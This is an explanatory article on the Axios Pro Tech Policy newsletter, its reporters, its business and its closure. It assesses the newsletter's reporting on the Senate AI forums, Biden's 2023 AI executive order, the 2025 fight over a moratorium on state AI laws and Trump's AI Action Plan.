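# Axios Pro Tech Policy and its coverage of AI policy in Washington

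## What Axios Pro Tech Policy was and how it ended

Axios Pro Tech Policy was a paid newsletter on how the US government regulates technology companies. Axios, a news company based in Arlington, Virginia, launched it on March 27, 2023 and closed it at the end of August 2025. Its reporters were Ashley Gold and Maria Curi. After it closed, they continued to cover AI policy together in a free Axios newsletter, AI+ Government, until Gold left for another outlet in the summer of 2026.

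Axios was five years old when it opened its subscription business, Axios Pro, in January 2022. Its free newsletters then had 2.4 million subscribers and an open rate of around 40%, according to *Axios launches $599-a-year Pro newsletters* (Turvill and Kersley, 2022). Axios stories are short and divided into labelled blocks. Each story opens with the news in a sentence or two. "Why it matters" then explains the stakes, and "Driving the news" describes the event behind the story. Further labels introduce bullet points, such as "What they're saying" for quotations and "Between the lines" for the reporter's own reading. The format suits people who read a lot of email, but it leaves little room for the text of a bill or the details of a leaked document, since a whole issue may run to about 1,700 words over four items.

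### The reporters and their market

In 2022, Roush reported in *Axios plans policy newsletters for tech, health care and energy* that the three policy newsletters would launch before the end of that year. By early 2023 Axios was aiming for February, but the tech newsletter didn't come out until late March.

*Axios hires Gold as tech policy reporter* (Ahmed, 2020) reported that Gold joined Axios in July 2020, nearly three years before the paid newsletter existed. She had previously covered tech policy in Congress, the federal agencies and the Supreme Court for Politico Pro, after helping to start Politico Pro's coverage of digital health, according to her biography at The Information, a subscription news site about the technology business. The Information hired her to help open its Washington bureau from January 2019. Its editors' announcement, reprinted in *The Information hires Politico's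 Gold* (Roush, 2018), praised her for "scooping technology executives' invitations to hearings". Curi came from Bloomberg Law, where she had reported on cybersecurity and telecoms since 2021, and had earlier worked at the trade newsletter Inside U.S. Trade, according to Talking Biz News. Mackenzie Weinger and David Nather edited the newsletter from its preview edition to its last issue.

Both reporters had learned the job at publications that sell detailed policy news to specialists. Axios was entering a market where Politico Pro already had a tech policy desk. Punchbowl News, a Washington outlet that covers Congress, sells a rival tech policy service. Punchbowl News' *Get ready for age verification* lists what its subscribers get along with a newsletter, namely monthly briefings with the reporters, text messages about breaking stories, invitation-only events and private polling of congressional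 staff and lobbyists.

### Inside an issue

Axios (2023) sent out a preview edition on March 15, 2023, with two stories and an invitation to a launch party at a bar on Capitol Hill. Neither story was about AI. (That changed quickly: in the autumn Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, began a series of closed meetings on the subject.)

Gold argued in her lead story that Congress was unlikely to pass antitrust bills aimed at the largest technology companies. She barely explained what the bills would do, and her story was closer to a vote count. Ken Buck, the House Republican who had pushed hardest for such bills, had lost his subcommittee post, and his Democratic partner David Cicilline was leaving Congress. Axios had contacted all six Republican senators who had signed on to the main bill in the previous Congress. Chuck Grassley's spokesperson stressed his continuing support, and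 the others declined to comment. An unnamed Republican lobbyist thought a narrower bill on app stores had better prospects. These details are of little use to the public, but they can help a lobbyist or a company's Washington office decide which bill to work on over the next month.

The same story quoted a memo, "obtained by Axios", that the Republican staff of the Senate Judiciary Committee had written for a hearing. Such material can produce scoops, which are stories that an outlet publishes before its competitors, often using a leaked document or an unnamed source. An exclusive is a story that only one outlet has, often because an office or a company chose to give it the information first. The preview's second story was an exclusive. Amdocs, which sells software to telecoms companies, gave Curi the results of an online survey of 1,000 US consumers. Nearly half thought the federal government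 was responsible for fair access to the internet, and 18% thought the companies were.

The difference affects how far a reader can rely on a story. The reader of an exclusive usually knows who supplied the information and can guess why, and in this case the newsletter openly called the results "clearly helpful to tech and telecom companies". A leaked memo is stronger evidence because its writers did not prepare it for the press, but the reader does not learn who passed it on or what they wanted. The distinction is not very firm, since an official who leaks a draft order to one reporter has also chosen who gets it first.

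### What subscribers paid

Axios Pro began with three newsletters covering mergers and investment in financial technology, health technology and retail. Turvill and Kersley reported that it had 16 staff and expected its readers to be executives, investment bankers and venture capitalists. One newsletter cost $599 a year. All of them cost $1,799 during the introductory offer and $2,499 afterward, and Axios was preparing bulk discounts for companies.

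Digiday's *Axios Pro generated $2 million in 2022* is the one detailed account of Axios Pro's sales. In its first year, Axios Pro signed up more than 3,000 paying subscribers and took in about $2 million. That is less than $670 per subscriber, so the typical customer seems to have bought one newsletter rather than the full set, or to have joined late in the year. Axios as a whole took in just under $100 million, so Pro's share was about 2%, not "less than 1%" as Digiday reported.

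Even so, 2% was far below the goal. Roy Schwartz, Axios's co-founder and president, had said in 2021 that he ultimately wanted Pro to supply half of the company's revenue. To reach that share if the rest of the business stayed the same size, Pro would have had to grow almost fiftyfold, to about 39,000 people paying the full $2,499. A spokesperson described Pro as still an investment for the company, which Digiday took to mean that it was losing money. Axios also reported that it had kept 100% of Pro's subscribers, but Pro was one year old and sold only annual subscriptions, so few of them can have had the chance to leave.

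Policy newsletters were part of the plan for growth. Nick Johnston, the publisher, said that potential customers had asked for them before they existed, and that people in these fields had to read "awesome scoops". All the figures above predate the tech policy newsletter. Axios does not seem to have made public how many people paid for it or how much it earned.

### The closure

On July 31, 2025, Axios (2025) told Axios Pro Tech Policy subscribers that while Congress was away in August, it would send one issue every Thursday and breaking news as it happened. On August 4, it emailed them that the paid policy newsletters were ending.

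In a cheerful email, Axios said it wanted to "fortify our free newsletters covering policy topics" and was therefore "bringing our policy coverage out from behind the Pro paywall". Darcy (2025), in *Axios' Quiet Retreat*, published the email the same day in Status, a newsletter about the media business, but called the change "a stumble in its quest to monetize insider information in Washington".

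Both accounts can be true, since free newsletters do reach more people and Axios did keep the reporters. But Darcy's account better fits Axios's finances, because a company that had hoped to earn half its income from subscriptions would be unlikely to give away a subscription product that was selling well and refund customers for the unused months. The retreat was limited to policy, since Axios's website still linked to Pro's newsletters on deals in October 2026. It is not known how badly the policy newsletters were doing, or whether the tech one did better or worse than those on health care and energy.

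The last issue came out on August 28, 2025. In it, Axios (2025) told subscribers who to contact about refunds and promised special Friday editions of AI+, its free AI newsletter, with Gold and Curi covering AI policy. Axios (2025) ended its energy policy title on the same day with nearly the same note.

Both stories in that final issue were about AI, and they show the kinds of law that AI policy in the United States relies on. The first covered AI laws in Colorado, California and Tennessee. These are statutes, which are laws passed by a legislature. A statute can bind companies and private people directly, and it stays in force until the legislature changes it or a court strikes it down. That same week, Colorado's legislature had to pass a bill to delay the start of the state's AI act from February to June 30, 2026.

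The second story was an exclusive about a letter from more than 30 groups to the White House budget office. The groups asked it to keep federal agencies from using Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, arguing that Grok violated President Trump's executive order against "woke AI". An executive order is a president's written instruction to federal agencies. The groups wrote to the budget office rather than to xAI because this order governed agencies' purchases and did not tell the company what to build. An executive order needs no vote in Congress, but it can draw only on powers that the Constitution or existing statutes already give the president, and a later president can revoke it.

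The lead story in the April 24, 2026 issue of the successor newsletter, Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026), reported that three agency steps due on March 11 under a Trump order against state AI laws were still not complete or public.

That order was part of a long dispute over preemption, the overriding of state law by federal law. Under the Constitution, a valid federal law prevails over a state law that conflicts with it. Congress can pass a statute barring states from regulating a subject, or a court can find that a state law interferes with a federal one. A president cannot cancel a state's AI law by executive order, and needs either a new statute or an agency that can find the power in an existing one. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection and competition agency, tried to use an existing statute on July 1, 2026. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) reported the next day that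 the agency had released a draft policy statement for public comment. In it, the agency argued that the FTC Act, its founding statute, can override a state law wherever state and federal regulation conflict.

### AI+ Government and after

The promised Friday editions became a separate newsletter, *AI+ Government*. Gold and Curi (2025) introduced it on September 12, 2025, as a free weekly on how governments in the United States and abroad shape and use AI. Weinger and Nather stayed on as editors. The newsletter dropped broadband and app stores, but its scope was otherwise much wider. Gold and Curi planned to cover government purchasing, workers' skills, Europe's rules, export controls and the carbon footprint of data centers, among other subjects.

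The reporting methods stayed the same. The first issue led with an exclusive interview with Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, followed by an exclusive on plans by the AI company Anthropic to double its Washington staff. Each story's subject was also its main source. With the paywall gone, Axios no longer depended on subscribers to pay for this coverage, but it had other income from the industry, including a deal with OpenAI that its chief executive discusses in Columbia Journalism Review's *Axios wants to save local news with AI*.

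It is unclear whether AI+ Government still appears. Axios' *Ashley Gold*, the reporter's author page, lists an edition for every Friday from April 3 to May 1, 2026, and the issue with the FTC story came out on July 2, a day early because of the Independence Day holiday. Gold then left for Semafor, another news company, as senior technology correspondent, according to WorldPing's *Semafor Taps Ashley Gold For Key Role Covering Technology*, a brief based on an August 2026 report in the trade publication Deadline. By November 20, 2026, AI+ Government was missing from Axios' newsletter list, *Sign up for free newsletters*, which named Curi as one of three writers of the daily AI+. The most likely explanation is that Axios folded the weekly back into AI+, where it had started as a Friday edition, sometime after Gold left. Axios does not appear to have announced this, and the newsletter's absence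 from a sign-up page is weak evidence that it ended.

Gold's new job, at Semafor, is better documented. On September 14, Gold reported in *House Democrat pushes global effort on AI rules* (2026) that House Democrats were circulating a letter asking Trump to lead an international effort on AI. *Youth-led AI safety group demands protections for young users* (2026) followed on October 21, and Semafor labelled both stories exclusives. Curi was still at Axios that month. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) covered the president's new "super intelligence" task force and the Cabinet split it would have to settle.

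## 2023 and 2024: the Senate AI forums and Biden's executive order

On April 13, 2023, seventeen days after Axios Pro Tech Policy launched, Axios reported that Chuck Schumer was showing experts a framework for regulating AI. *Schumer lays groundwork for Congress to regulate AI* relied on one unnamed source who had been briefed on the proposal. Axios ran the scoop as the top item in that morning's Axios AM, a free newsletter, rather than reserving it for paying readers. The newsletter credited the story to Gold and a colleague, Andrew Solender (Axios, 2023).

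The framework had four "guardrails". Three would require companies to identify who trained an algorithm and for what audience, disclose the source of its data, and explain how it arrives at its responses. The fourth was "transparent and strong ethical boundaries", which the story did not define. The requirement to explain responses would have been hard to meet because developers could not fully say why a large language model gave one answer rather than another.

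Schumer planned to spend several weeks refining the proposal. As majority leader he controlled the Senate's schedule, but Solender and Gold pointed out that a bill would need 60 of the 100 senators to overcome a filibuster, which lets the minority block a vote by prolonging debate. Any AI law would therefore need Republican support.

### The AI Insight Forums

Over the summer Schumer held private briefings on AI for senators, one of them classified, and then announced a series of "AI Insight Forums" for the autumn. He would lead them with Senators Martin Heinrich, a Democrat, and Todd Young and Mike Rounds, both Republicans.

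On August 28, unnamed sources gave Axios the guest list for the first forum, due on September 13. Axios' *Schumer to host Musk, Zuckerberg for AI forum* (2023) named Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Sundar Pichai of Google, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia and Bill Gates, among others. CNN (2023) credited Axios with reporting the list first. Schumer's office confirmed the guests the same day, according to The Hill's *Musk, tech CEOs to attend Schumer's AI Senate forum* (2023). The office clearly did not mind the list being public, and the sources may well have had its approval.

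On September 7, Axios obtained a copy of the forum's schedule. The forum would last at least six hours, in two three-hour sessions, rather than the two to three hours that sources had predicted in August. Senators could listen but could not make remarks or question the speakers. The notice presented this as an advantage, calling the forums "a dialogue between experts rather than a traditional committee hearing or briefing". This is the most solid reporting in the series because Axios quoted directly from a leaked document. The surrounding commentary was less precise. Axios expected "dozens of the world's biggest tech CEOs", whereas Fortune (2023) reported almost two dozen participants in total, including civil rights groups and labor leaders.

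Gold and Curi previewed the forum on September 12, in a story that Axios (2023) also ran in AI+. They reported three objections:

- Fight for the Future, an advocacy group, wanted more Black, brown, disabled and queer human rights organizations at the table.
- More than 70 artists who use generative AI had written to Schumer to complain that companies dominated the conversation.
- Other groups said that a closed meeting lacked transparency.

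Schumer answered in a floor speech that morning. Axios quoted him as promising "a balanced and diverse group at the table", with ethicists, academics, and labor and civil rights organizations as well as technology executives. This promise addressed who would be invited, but not the decision to meet behind closed doors.

Companies also used the preview to publicize their positions. A source close to OpenAI said Altman would stay for both sessions, and a source close to Nvidia said Huang would ask senators to examine existing laws before passing new ones. Neither remark was much of a secret, and anonymity mainly let the companies avoid naming a spokesperson. Janet Murguía, president of the Latino civil rights group UnidosUS, and Liz Shuler, president of the union federation AFL-CIO, gave Axios their views on the record.

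Axios's reporters waited outside the forum and questioned people as they came out. Schumer told them that more than 60 senators had attended the morning session, and that everyone at the table had raised a hand when asked whether government needed a role in regulating AI. The show of hands, which became the best-known moment of the day, is weak evidence of agreement because a company that wanted a light federal standard and a union that wanted strict rules could both have raised a hand. The account also came from Schumer, who hosted the forum. The independent material in the Axios report was a copy of Zuckerberg's prepared remarks and comments from other senators.

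Elizabeth Warren, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, was the sharpest of the critics. She told reporters that the executives were "sitting at a big roundtable, all by themselves" while the senators "ask no questions". She also wanted a bill to deal with Section 230, the law that shields online platforms from most liability for what their users post. Schumer told reporters that later forums could be open to the public, but they stayed closed.

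### Where the bills were

Axios's reporters expected Senate committees, not the forums, to write any AI law. Committees hold hearings on a subject and rewrite bills line by line before the full chamber votes. In its September 7 story, Axios predicted that the real work would happen at committee level "when all the celebrity CEOs are gone". It repeated the point in its September 12 preview and September 13 report.

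In the September 14 edition of Axios Pro Tech Policy, Curi counted four hearings on AI that week (Axios, 2023). On Tuesday, a Senate Judiciary subcommittee examined a framework by its leaders, the Democrat Richard Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley. Senator Jon Ossoff asked how a law should define AI systems, and Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, suggested looking at the most powerful models, the businesses that use AI in high-risk settings, and the data centers that run it. Hawley pressed Smith to raise the minimum age for Bing's chatbot to 18, but Smith declined to commit to it. The Commerce Committee held its own AI hearing at the same time, so senators on Judiciary had to go back and forth between the two. On Thursday, a Senate committee examined the government's purchases of AI, and a House panel examined federal agencies' use of it.

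Unlike the forum, these hearings were public and senators could ask questions. They also produced more specific proposals. Four senators from both parties introduced a bill that week to ban deceptive AI-generated content about federal candidates in political ads. Maria Cantwell, who chaired the Commerce Committee, announced a bill on deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, video or audio.

In the same edition, Gold reported a conversation with Senator Michael Bennet at a happy hour that the newsletter hosted. Bennet wanted a new agency to regulate digital platforms and AI, but acknowledged that some Republicans were uneasy about creating another agency. Schumer told Axios that the idea had support at the forum, but he did not endorse it.

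### From leaks to handouts

On October 13, Schumer's office gave Axios the date, topic and guest list of the second forum as an exclusive. The story consisted of a few lines of background, a quotation from the invitation and 21 names. By then the guest list had changed. Eight of the 21 came from companies or investment firms, and the rest were mostly academics, advocates and heads of nonprofits. The story's opening did not make this clear, and it counted SeedAI among the "AI companies". About ten days later, when Axios interviewed some of the guests, it correctly described SeedAI as a nonprofit.

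Those interviews were more useful than the list. Aidan Gomez, head of the AI company Cohere, complained that talk of existential risk distracted from "real tangible risks". Alexandra Reeve Givens of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, planned to challenge the idea that addressing AI's risks would hold back innovation.

Schumer's office then announced two forums, both on November 1, and Axios saw one of the invitations. Curi's preview in Axios (2023) listed the speakers on jobs and on "high-impact" uses such as health care and criminal justice. It also reported that many lawmakers expected AI to hit workers hard, while Rob Atkinson, of the think tank ITIF, planned to tell senators that major effects on employment were unlikely.

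The last two forums came in December, one on national security and one on "doomsday scenarios". Axios's preview mostly described what participants planned to say. Malo Bourgon, head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI, shared written remarks in advance, warning that developers would "soon be able to build AI systems that surpass human performance at most tasks" and that people could lose control of these systems without a better technical understanding of how they work.

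In a "reality check" placed above these remarks, Axios (2023) wrote that its reporters kept hearing that such scenarios were a distraction from nearer risks or "a fear tactic meant to entrench bigger players". This fairly reported opinion in Washington at the time, but it now looks dated. By September 2026, Hawley and Blumenthal had a bill that would have the Energy Department test advanced AI for dangers including loss of control, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Axios also told readers to expect more forums in 2024, but none were held, and the series ended at nine.

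This kind of coverage was hard to avoid because the forums were held behind closed doors. Reporters could learn beforehand who was going and what the guests planned to say, and afterward whatever people chose to repeat. They could not check whether a senator had learned anything or changed position.

### The roadmap

Rounds had told Gold that the four senators would publish their conclusions as early as March 2024. On April 9, Curi and Gold reported that the report was finished or nearly finished but would probably come out in May. They also reported that senators resented the closed sessions and the ban on questions, and that committee staff had expected to see more of the draft. One source told Axios (2024) that "basically everyone who isn't Schumer, Young, Rounds and Heinrich" was unhappy with the process, and committee members sensed "a little bit of bogarting of territory", meaning that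 the four were hogging a subject that belonged to others. Schumer's spokesperson replied that the forums were meant to supplement the committees' work.

This is the best story of the series, and it shows what a trade newsletter can do with anonymous sources. Staff members had good reason not to criticize the majority leader on the record. Readers learned from their complaint, five weeks ahead, that the committees were not eager to carry out Schumer's plan, which they could not have learned from an official guest list. The timing was also right, as the roadmap appeared on May 15.

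The Senate AI Working Group's roadmap was 31 pages long and drew on nine forums with more than 150 experts, according to Michigan Public (2024). The group's four senators presented it as a set of "areas of consensus" that deserved the Senate's consideration. Its firmest figure was a goal of spending $32 billion a year on AI work outside defense, to be reached "as soon as possible". Schumer planned to advance individual bills as they gained support, starting with those on elections, rather than pursue one large AI bill, according to Axios' *Bipartisan Senate group releases sweeping AI report* (2024). A scoop thirteen months earlier had described four guardrails, but IAPP's *U.S. Senate AI working group releases roadmap* found "minimal calls for explicit guardrails" in the document.

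Axios's story that day quoted only Schumer and Rounds. A week later, Roll Call's *Senate AI 'road map' potentially a dangerous detour, critics say* (2024) quoted critics. Maya Wiley, president of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, had taken part in the discussions and found the result "scant on details". She pointed to people who lose out on jobs, housing or schooling because of systems that even their developers cannot fully explain. Rashad Robinson, of the racial justice group Color Of Change, said Schumer was "not taking AI seriously".

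Rumman Chowdhury, a US science envoy who had also briefed the senators, wanted more on criminal justice and on apps that track women's health, but was not surprised. "It's not regulation, it's not legislation, it's a guidance document," Chowdhury said. Software companies, by contrast, welcomed the promise of federal money. (The number of organizations lobbying Washington on AI had nearly tripled in 2023, to 460.)

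Roll Call also noted that the roadmap left out extinction, a risk that hundreds of researchers and executives had warned of a year earlier. That is accurate but a little harsh, since the roadmap did mention "potential long-term risk scenarios".

Congress did not pass a comprehensive AI law. On the day the roadmap came out, The Washington Times (2024) called the chances of one before the November election "grim". More than two years later, after Congress had fought over whether to block states' AI laws, Roll Call found no AI safety bill with enough support to pass. Cantwell, who in September 2023 had thought Congress could legislate within a year, was by then in the minority and still asking for federal standards in floor speeches. Gold, now at Semafor, was covering the stalemate. Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, wanted to pass a narrow bill requiring companies to build a "kill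 switch" into AI, but told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress' AI safety window is closing*, that an AI bill "would be impossible" before the midterm elections.

### Biden's executive order

The White House, which did not need 60 votes, moved faster than the Senate. On October 25, 2023, Axios obtained an invitation to a White House AI event the following Monday, and several sources said President Biden's executive order would be released there. The order came out that Monday, as Axios' *AI executive order expected Monday* (2023) had reported.

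Two days later Axios had a draft of the order itself, more than 100 pages long and dated October 23. Axios' *Draft AI executive order features civil rights, immigration* (2023) led with algorithmic bias, meaning unfair treatment of some groups by automated systems. It then listed what the draft would have agencies do:

- The Labor Department would publish guidance for federal contractors on avoiding discrimination when they use AI in hiring.
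- The housing department would address tenant screening systems that may break fair housing or credit reporting law.
- Two financial regulators would receive encouragement, though no order, to check for bias in the models that lenders use to judge borrowers.
- The government would make immigration easier for AI experts, possibly by overhauling the H-1B visa for skilled workers.

The leak was genuine. The signed order included the civil rights language that Axios had quoted, about building on "the important steps that have already been taken".

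Under a much stranger item further down, Axios reported, AI models that needed more than a certain amount of computing power "would be considered malicious" until the commerce secretary had finished a technical evaluation. Read literally, this meant the government would treat every very large model as hostile, regardless of who built it or what it did.

The signed order contains nothing of the kind. In the text printed in the Federal Register (2023), a model above the threshold counts as having "potential capabilities that could be used in malicious cyber-enabled activity", such as hacking. The phrase appears in a passage telling the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies, which rent out computing power, to report any foreign customer who used their machines to train such a model. The label would trigger a report to the government but would not ban or restrict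 the model. Biden's message to Congress, printed as House Document 118-75, likewise describes the passage as "record-keeping and reporting requirements".

To meet the threshold, a model had to be trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations (single steps of arithmetic), on a cluster of connected machines in one data center with a theoretical top speed of 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second. A cluster of exactly that capacity would take about twelve days to reach the limit at its theoretical top speed, and longer in practice.

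Someone probably shortened a long legal definition to one word and lost its meaning. Axios was paraphrasing, so the draft could have had cruder wording, but the part of Axios's sentence about waiting for the commerce secretary closely follows the signed text, and the White House had only a week left to make changes.

The draft story's bigger weakness was that it left out the order's main demand on AI companies. Bloomberg obtained a draft with the same date and published its own story that evening. Bloomberg Law's *Biden AI Order Empowers Agencies to Hit Wide-Ranging Risks* (2023) said near the top that developers of powerful systems would have to report their training and testing to the government. Bloomberg showed better news judgment, but it wrongly presented the requirement as a use of the government's power as a big customer. The signed order relied on the Defense Production Act, a law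 that lets the president direct private industry for national defense.

Under the signed order, companies developing the most powerful models had to tell the government about their training plans, how they protected the models from theft, and the results of red-team tests, in which people try to make a model misbehave. Until the Commerce Department set its own criteria, the requirement applied to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. For models trained mainly on biological data, such as DNA sequences, the threshold was a thousand times lower.

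Curi and Gold led with the requirement to share test results in Axios' *Biden's "aggressive" AI order will make firms share some test data* (2023), published on October 30, the day of the signing. They worked from a White House fact sheet and a briefing by an unnamed official. The official told them that the provision would not restrict any AI tool already on the market, and that the White House had not warned the industry about its use of the Defense Production Act. They reported that companies would have to share results before making a model public, but the order's reporting section sets no such deadline and calls for information "on an ongoing basis".

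By November 1 Axios had the full text, and its analysis was much better than the story on the draft. Axios' *What's in Biden's AI executive order — and what's not* (2023) called the testing requirements, which the draft story had omitted five days earlier, the order's "most significant and stringent provision". Experts told Axios that the threshold would exclude nearly every AI service then available. The order also created no license that the government could refuse, so it was unclear what the government could do if it disliked a company's test results. Companies did not have to disclose their training data either, although such disclosure had been one of the guardrails in Schumer's framework.

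Schumer called the order "a good first start" and said that the problem could not be solved without legislation. Axios warned that a later president could reverse the order, but still expected it to be "the only AI law of the land" for a long time unless Congress united. The order had been in force for less than fifteen months when Trump revoked it in January 2025, as Linklaters' *New U.S. AI executive order favors tech innovation while prioritizing security* (2026) recounts. Congress had passed no law to preserve its testing and reporting rules.

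## 2025: the fight over state AI laws and Trump's AI Action Plan

By 2025, state legislatures were writing most of the new rules for AI in the United States. That spring, House Republicans tried to stop them by putting a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a tax and spending bill containing much of President Trump's agenda. The Senate then had to decide whether to keep the moratorium, and Axios Pro Tech Policy closely covered the debate through the last week of June.

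### Why the ban involved broadband money

Republicans were passing the bill through budget reconciliation, a fast procedure for changes to spending and taxes. The Senate can debate a reconciliation bill for only 20 hours, so the minority can't filibuster it and a simple majority can pass it. Under the Byrd Rule, a senator can object to any provision that has no effect on the budget, or whose effect is "merely incidental" to its real purpose. If the presiding officer agrees, the provision is removed unless 60 senators vote to waive the rule. The Senate parliamentarian advises on the text beforehand, in a review known as a "Byrd bath", according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Senate's Byrd Rule* (2025).

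The House had passed a ban with no money attached. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, pointed out that such a ban was unlikely to survive the Byrd Rule. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, therefore made the ban a condition of a grant, because rules about who can receive federal money usually count as budgetary. On June 5, Axios (2025) reported that the committee's text set aside $500 million under BEAD, the federal broadband funding program, and withheld it from states that regulated AI. The condition covered nearly any state law that "limits, restricts, or otherwise regulates" AI or automated decision systems.

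BEAD already had $42.45 billion, and senators disagreed about whether the condition would apply to that money too. The pressure on states depended largely on the answer. Utah, for example, had a BEAD allocation of $317 million. Its proportional share of the new $500 million would be less than $4 million, which it could afford to turn down to keep its AI laws. Turning down the whole allocation would be much harder.

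Cruz's office told reporters that the condition applied only to the new $500 million because the government had already committed all the older money to the states, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz Revises AI Moratorium, Claims it Doesn't Target BEAD Funding* (2025). Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, disagreed. The states had not yet committed that money to the companies that would build the networks, and she argued in *Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding* that Cruz's text would prevent them from doing so until they certified that they would stop enforcing their AI laws. The agency running BEAD could also take back a state's money and reissue it with the AI condition attached.

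Cantwell made the stronger argument because her analysis cited specific clauses, while Cruz's office relied on the Congressional Budget Office, which estimates what bills cost and doesn't decide how agencies may apply them. The provision never became law, so nobody had to settle the question.

### The last week of June

Curi saw Cruz's revised text before the committee released it. In the June 23 issue, Axios (2025) reported that the parliamentarian had approved the provision and that the "moratorium" was now called a "temporary pause", though it still lasted ten years. Sources said that a new clause setting aside $25 million for AI infrastructure contracts had helped the provision pass the Byrd rule review.

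On the $42 billion question, the story quoted only an advocacy group opposed to the pause and unnamed Democratic staff, because Cruz's office had not responded. Subscribers read one side two days before Cruz answered publicly. Axios also reported "fierce bipartisan pushback" and plans for amendments to remove the pause, so subscribers would have expected it to reach the Senate floor and struggle there.

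In the same issue, Gold interviewed Jeff Jackson, North Carolina's Democratic attorney general. Gold asked about the most common argument for the pause, that small companies struggle to comply with many different state laws. Jackson sympathized but thought the real choice was "a patchwork from 50 states against the overwhelming likelihood of nothing". As a member of the House, he had heard from its Republican leaders that they would block every AI bill, including narrow bipartisan ones. Jackson is a partisan source, but his prediction has held up well so far.

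On June 24, Axios (2025) reported where people stood on the pause. Cruz argued that light regulation of new technologies had historically helped American innovation and jobs. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said the pause would help hold back "AI Doomerism" on the left. Outside Congress, the National Association of Manufacturers also warned of a fifty-state patchwork in *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support*, a collection of endorsements that Cruz's committee published.

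Opponents of the pause had different objections. Democrats called tying it to broadband funds a "hostage situation". Mike Davis, a conservative activist, feared that technology companies would use the pause to censor conservatives, whom some state laws were meant to protect. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, wanted to protect her state's musicians from AI imitations. Vice President JD Vance disliked the idea of California regulating AI but sympathized with Blackburn about the musicians, and said he could "go both ways".

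A reader of this story would rightly have thought the outcome uncertain. Republicans held 53 seats, so four of them could remove the provision by voting with all the Democrats. Broadband Breakfast counted three Republican opponents on June 25: Blackburn, Josh Hawley and Ron Johnson. The most useful clue in the Axios story was Blackburn's statement that she was "willing to work with Chairman Cruz" on protecting state laws until there was a national standard. The next day, after a hearing, Cruz called Blackburn into a side room for about 20 minutes.

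On June 26, Axios reported that it had seen a proposal for a two-year pause that Blackburn had privately sent to Cruz. The proposal would have exempted existing state AI laws, including Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which protects artists and other people from AI-generated imitations. It would also have exempted laws on children's online safety and civil liability. Blackburn's spokesperson confirmed the proposal but said that the senator "remains opposed to the provision".

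This was the best of the week's stories. A leaked document showed that a leading public critic of the pause was negotiating over its terms, and the spokesperson answered on the record. Subscribers had reason to expect a deal, and Blackburn announced one three days later, on the night of Sunday, June 29, according to Communications Daily (2025), a telecoms trade publication.

On June 30, Axios reported that the provision would last five years instead of ten and would exempt state laws on children's online safety and on people's names, images and likenesses. It also reported that Blackburn's plan for an amendment to strip the provision "is now scrapped".

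That story was accurate when it came out, but it made the deal look more secure than it was, and anyone who read nothing else would have expected a five-year pause to become law within days. It left out the Democrats, although Cantwell and Senator Ed Markey introduced their own amendment to remove the provision that same day. IAPP reported that Cantwell called the compromise "Section 230 on steroids" because she thought it would protect AI and social media companies from lawsuits and state rules. Communications Daily was more careful, reporting only that Republicans "appeared closer" to keeping the pause.

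### The vote

The deal lasted about a day. According to Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington, Blackburn abandoned it during a 27-hour series of amendment votes and joined Cantwell, Markey and Susan Collins, a Maine Republican, in an amendment to remove the pause. The Senate adopted the amendment 99 to 1 early on July 1. Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, cast the only vote against it.

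Axios (2025) reported that Blackburn had dropped the agreement, but it didn't explain why. Hendrix (2025), in *US Senate Drops Proposed Moratorium on State AI Laws in Budget Vote*, reported her reasons. She had concluded that the compromise could still let technology companies "exploit kids, creators, and conservatives", and she wanted Congress to pass federal protections before blocking state ones. Cruz blamed "outside interests". The outside pressure included opposition to the pause from 17 Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general.

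The margin of 99 to 1 exaggerates the opposition to preemption. By the time of the vote, Cruz had given up and was urging colleagues to remove the provision, as he did himself. He had suggested a voice vote, which would not have recorded how each senator voted, but Blackburn asked for a recorded one. A vote on the original provision a week earlier might have been close. The rest of the bill passed by 51 votes to 50, and Trump signed it on July 4. Brett Guthrie, who chaired the House Energy and Commerce Committee, promised to keep working on preemption.

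### The AI Action Plan

Meanwhile, the White House was finishing the AI Action Plan that Trump had ordered in January. Axios previewed it on July 17, relying on two people briefed on the document. Readers can check most of the preview's claims against the plan itself, which the White House published on July 23, five weeks before Axios Pro Tech Policy closed.

The sources said the plan was 20 pages long. *Unpacking Trump's AI Action Plan* (Lima-Strong, 2025) described the published version as a 28-page roadmap, but the plan's numbered pages end at 23, the figure Axios used after publication. The sources were close, and they may have seen an earlier draft.

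A more important claim was that the plan "largely lays out the Trump administration's aspirations for AI". The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) does include aspirations, such as "a new golden age of human flourishing". It also recommends more than 90 actions, by the count in ANSI's *White House Releases New AI Action Plan* (2025), and names the agency responsible for most of them. Almost none have deadlines, and some are vague, such as exploring "the need for" a nationwide water permit for data centers. Others were ready to carry out, including a Federal Trade Commission review of its past investigations of AI companies and tests of frontier models for national security risks by the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

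Victoria LaCivita, a White House spokesperson, had told Axios that the plan would be "strong, specific, and actionable" and go "beyond the details reported here". Her description was more accurate than the sources'.

The preview's biggest omission was state law. Sixteen days after the Senate vote, readers would have wanted to know whether the White House would try again. Under the published plan, agencies that fund AI projects would consider a state's "AI regulatory climate" and limit funding where the state's rules might make that funding less effective. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) would examine whether state AI laws interfered with its work. Lima-Strong called this "a soft moratorium". After the plan was published, Axios' *Trump's AI Action Plan gives AI industry lots to smile about* missed this too, listing preemption among the issues "not directly addressed". That is true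 of preemption in the strict sense, but the plan revived Cruz's method of using federal money to discourage state laws.

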